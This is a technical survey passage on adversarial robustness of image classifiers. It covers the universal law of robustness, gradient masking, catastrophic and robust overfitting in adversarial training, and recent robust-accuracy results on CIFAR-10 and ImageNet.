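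A large Lipschitz constant shows only that the output is steep somewhere, which may be far from typical inputs. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared gradient. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore bounds the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. This measure also suits classifiers better, since rescaling a network's output changes its Lipschitz constant but not its predictions. The paper considers a finite class of $e^p$ classifiers with $p\ge n$, under isoperimetry and mild regularity conditions. It shows that in high dimensions, any classifier in the class whose training error is clearly below the class's lowest test error has an average distance of at most order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$. When $p=n$, this bound is again of order $1/\sqrt d$.

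### Two-layer networks with weights of any size

Some condition on the size of the parameters is generally necessary, because a single very large number can encode many functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter and a very complicated activation function that fits at least three quarters of up to $2^d/100$ random labels with a Lipschitz constant of only order $d^{3/2}$.

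Before the universal law, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that, for random inputs and labels, any two-layer network of width $m$ that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{n/m}$, however large its weights. This is the universal law's rate with $p=md$. The conjecture implies that robust fitting takes about one neuron per example, whereas plain fitting can take far fewer.

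In July 2026, Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{m\log(Cmnd)}},$$

where $c$ and $C$ are constants that depend only on the number of linear pieces in the activation. For $n=50{,}000$, $d=3{,}072$ and $m=500$, the conjectured rate is 10, and the logarithm reduces it to 2 if both constants are 1.

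The earlier proofs cover the set of possible weights with a finite grid, which is impossible when the weights are unbounded. Shmalo covers the set of functions that the network can compute. Two neurons with weights of a million and minus a million may cancel almost completely, so huge weights need not produce a complicated function. To exploit this, the proof first merges all neurons that switch on or off at the same hyperplane and writes the network as

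$$f(x)=v\cdot x+b+\sum_j\alpha_j\,\max(0,\,u_j\cdot x-t_j),\qquad \|u_j\|=1,$$

with a different hyperplane for every $j$. Now choose a point on the $j$-th hyperplane that lies on none of the others. Crossing the hyperplane there in the direction $u_j$ changes the slope by exactly $\alpha_j$, because no other neuron switches nearby. But all slopes of $f$ lie between $-\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ and $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, so $|\alpha_j|\le2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)$. A function with a small Lipschitz constant therefore has a description with bounded coefficients, whatever the original weights were. A finite grid over these coefficients has a logarithm of order $md$, up to logarithmic factors, and the rest of the argument resembles Bubeck and Sellke's.

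This argument applies to inputs in a ball. On a sphere the bound has an extra factor, and on a circle it fails because a neuron switches at only two points. It also fails for smooth activations, because the difference $(\sigma(u\cdot x+\eta)-\sigma(u\cdot x))/\eta$ stays smooth as $\eta$ shrinks, while its two coefficients grow without limit. For general activations, Shmalo proves the conjecture without the logarithm at width one when $n$ is large enough relative to $d$, but leaves much of the range of larger widths open.

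Shmalo constructs a ReLU network of width $2n$ that fits $n$ nearly perpendicular inputs with a Lipschitz constant below 5, so two neurons per example are enough in that case. It is unknown whether narrower two-layer networks can achieve the rate $\sqrt{n/m}$.

### Other data and other outputs

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a bound without this condition for data in a bounded region, but the bound loses the factor $d$ and falls to order $\sqrt{n/p}$. A second bound, of order $n^{1/d}$, holds for any number of parameters. With 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, so the second bound is informative only for low-dimensional data.

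Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, weakened the conditions while keeping the rate $\sqrt{nd/p}$:

- Inputs may have heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. This covers suitably scaled log-concave distributions, with a small loss that depends on $\log d$.
- In a mixture of distributions, the bound depends on the average of their isoperimetry constants instead of the worst one.
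- Networks may have several outputs. The bound on the usual Lipschitz constant loses a factor of $\sqrt K$ for $K$ outputs, and nothing if the noise is independent of the input.
- Successive inputs may depend on each other, as long as they form a stationary Markov chain. The dependence only increases the number of examples needed.

The first extension excludes large networks because it requires $p$ times a logarithm to be at most $61n$. With 50,000 examples, it covers only networks with at most about 790,000 parameters. Peter proves that some restriction of this kind is necessary.

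Peter also gives explicit constants, which show that the general theorem is far from practical sizes. For an exact fit of random $\pm1$ labels with $p=n=50{,}000$ and $d=3{,}072$, the baseline lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most 0.055, although the rate alone gives 55. Any function that takes the values $+1$ and $-1$ at two points of the unit sphere already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. With one parameter per example, the explicit bound exceeds 1 only when $d$ is above about a million. Peter did not try to optimise these constants, so the true threshold may be much lower.

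### Robustness on new examples

Could a network large enough to fit its training data robustly still fail under attack on new examples? More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, show that it must if the labels are noisy and the network fits them too well. Let $\hat R$ be the ordinary squared training loss. An attack of $\ell_2$ radius $\rho$ changes each output by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(f)\rho$, so the robust training loss is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+\mathrm{Lip}(f)\rho)^2$. The robust test loss is at least $\nu$, because no predictor can do better than the noise level. The gap between the two is therefore at least

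$$\nu-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\rho\big)^2 .$$

If a network with a Lipschitz constant of 5 fits the training data perfectly, then with $\nu=0.25$ and $\rho=0.06$ its robust training loss is at most 0.09 and its robust test loss is at least 0.25. Its ordinary test loss is also at least 0.25. The gap between robust training and test loss comes from memorising noise, so the inequality does not show that robustness itself is harder to achieve on new examples.

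*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* cites a 2018 proof that, for a mixture of normal distributions in $d$ dimensions, learning a classifier that resists $\ell_\infty$ attacks can take order $\sqrt d$ times as many examples as learning an ordinary one. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is about 55. A larger network cannot make up for this kind of shortage of examples.

### Measurements of size and robustness

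Mądry and colleagues trained networks of different sizes against attacks on MNIST. From the plots, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached roughly 95% at around 3 million. The law's threshold $nd$ is 47 million if $d$ is the number of pixels. Bubeck and Sellke suggest setting $d$ to the number of dimensions in which digits really vary instead. If that number is between 15 and 150, $nd$ is between about 1 million and 9 million, which overlaps with the measured range.

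The same reasoning suggests that a network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters to fit ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, robustly. Robustly trained networks in 2021 had 100 million to 1 billion parameters, so Bubeck and Sellke raise the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not yet exist only because networks were too small. They call the comparison highly speculative. The range for the effective dimension is wide enough to be consistent with many outcomes, and the experiments measured $\ell_\infty$ robustness on test images, whereas the law concerns training error and the $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant. The law also requires noisy labels, and MNIST labels contain very little noise.

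Size also helped in other experiments. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that test accuracy and the average distance to the decision boundary both increased with width. Shmalo trained two-layer ReLU networks on 192 random inputs with random labels, penalising large weights to keep the Lipschitz constant low. Going from 24 to 384 neurons reduced the measured constant only from 5.5 to 4.8, while the rate $\sqrt{n/m}$ fell from 2.8 to 0.7. Extra width therefore improved smoothness much less than the lower bound allows, although training may not have found the smoothest possible fit.

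Wu and colleagues reported in 2021 that wider networks can be less stable under perturbation. This is consistent with all the lower bounds above, which rule out small robust networks but do not guarantee that large ones are robust. Peter cites a theoretical example from 2023 that compares how sensitive two high-dimensional models are to changes in the input. A random-features model, which trains only the last layer, stays non-robust however many parameters it has. A tangent-kernel model with an even activation achieves the robustness that the law permits once $p$ reaches order $nd$.

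## The loss surface measured in real adversarial training

Gao and colleagues' theorem does not establish how close a practical attack comes to the worst point in the ball, or how well training lowers the robust loss in networks of ordinary size. Researchers have measured both, mostly on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Restarting the attack

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with 100,000 restarts per image. The final losses were tightly clustered on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but the attacks ended at different points. Two endpoints were typically about as far apart as two random points in the ball, which for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 is 1.4 times the pixel range. The directions to different endpoints were nearly perpendicular. Along the straight line between two endpoints, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

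The loss around an image has many separate peaks of similar height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much higher peaks than PGD, though they accepted that isolated higher peaks could exist.

Loss peaks of similar height can still differ enough to change whether an image is classified correctly. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that increasing the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered the accuracy of an adversarially pre-trained CIFAR-10 network only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Adding 1,000 random restarts lowered it to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 test images. The sampling error is about 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. An image counts as an error if any attempt succeeds, so small differences in loss matter near the decision boundary.

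### Gradient masking

A network can resist gradient attacks without being robust. If the loss is very flat or very jagged around an input, the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction, even when adversarial examples are close by. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, trained networks with PGD and then tested them against other attacks, including AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs. The table gives test error under each attack.

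| | LeNet on MNIST, radius 0.4 | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD as used in training | 8.6% | 55.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.9% | 55.0% |
| AutoPGD, 100 steps | 15.2% | 57.3% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 steps | 19.6% | 50.6% |

On CIFAR-10, Square Attack is the weakest attack, as expected, because it uses less information. On MNIST, it causes more than twice as many errors as the training attack, so the gradients there must be misleading.

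*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) goes through the usual checks for gradient masking. PGD should lower accuracy more than FGSM, an attack with no limit on the perturbation should reduce accuracy to zero, and extra steps or restarts should make little difference. The check on extra steps can miss most of the problem. On the MNIST network, going from 50 to 100 steps lowered measured accuracy by 2 percentage points, while Square Attack lowered it by 11. Researchers now usually report accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes Square Attack and two versions of AutoPGD.

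### How the radius changes the surface over weights

Liu and colleagues also studied how the perturbation radius $\rho$ affects the descent over weights. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights changes at a rate of at most $\Lambda_1$ as the weights move and $\Lambda_2$ as the input moves. Then for any two weight settings,

$$\|\nabla L_*(W)-\nabla L_*(W')\|\ \le\ \Lambda_1\|W-W'\|+2\rho\Lambda_2 .$$

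The last term does not shrink as $W'$ approaches $W$, because it accounts for kinks in the robust loss, where the worst perturbation jumps from one peak to another.

The simplest example from Liu and colleagues has one input, $x=1$, one weight $w$ and the loss $\ln(1+e^{wx})$, so training should make $w$ negative. With a perturbation radius of $\rho$, the worst input is $1+\rho$ when $w$ is positive and $1-\rho$ when $w$ is negative. The slope of the robust loss therefore jumps at $w=0$, from $(1-\rho)/2$ on the left to $(1+\rho)/2$ on the right. With $\rho=0.6$ the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, and gradient descent still decreases $w$. With $\rho=1.2$ they are $-0.1$ and 1.1, so the minimum is at $w=0$ and the trained model ignores its input. Liu and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers, a constant output is always optimal once the radius is large enough.

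In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a larger perturbation radius gave smaller gradients during the first 2,000 updates, and the weights took longer to leave the region around their random start. During the last 2,000 updates, a larger radius gave larger gradients. Ordinary training ended with gradients near zero, but in adversarial training the weights were still bouncing around. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, also grew with the radius, which means the minima were sharper.

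Liu and colleagues tested whether abrupt changes in the adversarial perturbations cause this sharpness by shifting the trained weights slightly and repeating the attack. Shifting the weights in a random direction hardly changed the robust error or the adversarial examples, but shifting them in the direction of greatest curvature raised the robust error steeply and led the attack to very different perturbations.

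Starting with a small radius and increasing it gradually helps training move away from its random initialisation. On MNIST, this lowered the error under Square Attack from 19.6% to 16.8%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered ResNet-18's error under AutoPGD from 57.3% to 55.7% at best. Combining three networks saved during a single run, in which the learning rate was periodically reset, reduced the error to 50.3% even with a constant radius. Slow progress at the start of training seems to account for only a small part of the error on CIFAR-10.

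The LeNet results show that adversarial training can work at a radius of 0.4, so the earlier failure of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to train successfully above 0.3 did not reflect a fundamental limit. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that failure and calls it understandable because people can see such large distortions, but visibility to people does not prevent a network from learning. At 0.5, no classifier can succeed because an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey.

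### Attacking the weights as well

If sharp minima are a problem, a trainer can look for flat ones. Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang proposed in 2020, adds a second attacker that changes the weights:

$$\min_W\ \max_V\ L_*(W+V)\qquad\text{with } \|V_l\|\le\gamma\|W_l\| \text{ for every layer } l.$$

Each training step finds a small change $V$ to the weights $W$ that raises the loss on the attacked inputs, then updates $W$ using the gradient at $W+V$. A sharp minimum has a high loss at $W+V$, so training moves towards flatter regions. The limit on $V$ is relative to the size of each layer's weights because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network in opposite directions can change the curvature without changing the function.

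Loss surfaces need to be measured at the same attack radius before their flatness can be compared. An attack lowers the margins of correctly classified examples, which moves them to a more curved part of the loss. If it cuts $y\,w\cdot x$ from 3 to 1 in logistic regression, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output becomes 4.4 times as large. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) reports this sharpening. A robust network can therefore have a sharper training loss surface than a non-robust one.

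### Sudden collapse under one-step training

Each training update with ten-step PGD takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. FGSM needs much less, but networks trained with it can lose their robustness to stronger attacks almost at once, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

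Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. Validation accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network continued to resist FGSM. Between two sets of saved weights 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% and accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped from 0.82 to zero, so the one-step attack no longer approximated the stronger one.

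A three-step PGD attack would not have revealed the collapse, because accuracy under it rose to 86%. With steps of 2/255, this attack can move a pixel by at most 6/255, but the same limit applied before the collapse, so it does not explain the rise. The rise is a case of gradient masking. Images also became fragile at different times. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median one, and images with small margins tended to fail first.

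Gao and colleagues' theorem is consistent with all of this, since it bounds the loss only against the attack used in training. Pan found that this surrogate loss can stay nearly flat while the network loses its robustness. Pan evaluated the network along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. With fresh FGSM attacks at every point, the surrogate loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its initial value.

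Pan concludes that the weights drift along such paths because the training loss does almost nothing to bring them back. That explains why the network does not recover, but not why the weights drift away in the first place. Random drift is an unlikely cause, because the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Pan also acknowledges that the drift has a consistent direction in plain FGSM training.

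Overshooting is a more specific cause. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that shortly before the collapse, FGSM starts to return a few points with a lower loss than the original images. FGSM does this in the one-weight model $f(w,\delta)=w\delta+\delta^3$ when $w$ is slightly negative, because it steps to a point where the output is closer to the correct label than at the original input. A network that bends its output in this way can lower the surrogate loss without becoming robust. In the paper's experiments, penalising these lower-loss points during training prevented the collapse.

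*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern appears. Here the FGSM perturbation acts as the trigger. This fits Pan's observation that accuracy under FGSM also rose during the collapse.

According to *SORA* (2026), Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that starting FGSM from a random point can prevent the collapse. Pan instead checks validation accuracy under PGD after each epoch and, if it has dropped, resets the weights to their running average. The latest 100 batches contribute only about 5% of this average, so it changes slowly. Pan combined the resets with a loss that keeps the outputs on clean and attacked images similar. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs with this loss collapsed without resets, but none of the four runs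 with resets did, and they reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. The resets failed for plain FGSM training, where the average drifted too.

One-step training can also stay stable at large scale. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer on ImageNet using only one-step attacks. It kept 50.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 52.5% when the final stage of training used three steps. The attack radius was 4/255, half the usual one for CIFAR-10, which may have made a collapse less likely.

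### Robust overfitting

Training with a multi-step attack usually prevents the sudden collapse but not robust overfitting, in which the robust training loss keeps falling while robust test error gradually rises. Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting in 2020.

Optimisation succeeds in the experiments that Liu and colleagues cite. Large enough networks reached almost zero training error under attack, as one would expect from the convergence theorems. The loss of robustness appears only on examples not used in training.

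*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares networks at their most robust point in training with the same networks at the end. The test images that became vulnerable in between were still classified correctly without an attack, but they were closer to the decision boundary. The paper proposes that the network keeps its useful features but also memorises noise in the training images, which an attacker can exploit.

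*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes the decline to forgetting. Early in training, networks use features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, but they later lose these features. The same measurements show that networks lose almost all of them in the sudden collapse. Forgetting and memorising could easily happen together, so a correlation over time does not show which one causes the loss of robustness. Fu and Wang's kernel theory also offers an explanation, but only for the near-start regime.

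If memorisation is the main cause, more training images should help, and they do. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, mixed CIFAR-10 images with images from a set of 50 million generated by a diffusion model. They trained a vision transformer for 1,000 epochs at 8/255 and tested the final weights, with no early stopping.

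| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

With real images alone, the network trains on each of the 50,000 images 1,000 times. When 90% of the training examples it processes are generated, it trains on each real image about 100 times and a typical generated image about once. Clean accuracy also improved by 17 points, so the network trained only on real images was overfitting in the ordinary sense too.

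With enough data, longer training helps again. Using 80% generated images, Wu and colleagues raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.3% to 72.5% by extending training from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs. When data are scarce, the usual precaution is to keep the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on validation images.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed its entries in July 2026, when the most recent dated from 2024. The best CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results both came from MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training. The leaderboard omits Wang and colleagues' largest network, which scores 8.9 points above the leaderboard's best ImageNet entry on the same kind of test, with 5,000 images. The table's 2020 result is the RobustBench figure reported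 in *Auto-ART* (2026).

| | Test and $\ell_\infty$ radius | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues' fast training, 2020 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% |
| Wide residual network with 50 million generated images, 2023 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 74% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.0% |
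| MeanSparse, 2024 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 71.0% |

Much of the improvement came from scale. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to reach 74% on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues gained less than one point by switching to a larger transformer trained for 2,000 epochs, and nearly three more by training it for 10,000. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web, and beat the previous record by 11.4 points. They limited the computation by doing most of the training on small images with one-step attacks.

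Their network was also more robust to attacks it had not trained against, improving on the best earlier results for $\ell_\infty$-trained networks by about 14 points under $\ell_2$ attacks and 13 under $\ell_1$ attacks, which limit the sum of all pixel changes. In this experiment, training with one attack gave useful protection against a larger family of attacks, a result Gao and colleagues could not guarantee.

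To predict the returns from further scaling, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters and fitted the test loss with

$$c_0+\frac{c_1}{p^{\alpha}}+\frac{c_2}{n^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of training images. The values of $c_0$ and $c_2$ depend on how realistic the generated images are. Even with perfectly realistic images and unlimited compute, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the network with 74% used. An extrapolation that long is necessarily rough.

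In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. About a tenth of the images no longer looked like their original class, so a network that misclassifies them may be giving a sensible answer. The wide separation between CIFAR-10 classes evidently does not guarantee that every image within the attack radius still looks like its original class. Some of the remaining error on this test therefore comes from images whose labels no longer fit.

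*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations as a training signal, alongside the images the model generates. Adding the representations improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Robust networks still make more mistakes on ordinary images than standard networks do. In Bunzel's comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 network has 93.6% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet the gap is 12.2 points. Part of the ImageNet gap comes from differences in architecture, but robust networks still average 8.5 points below ordinary networks with the same or the closest standard architecture.
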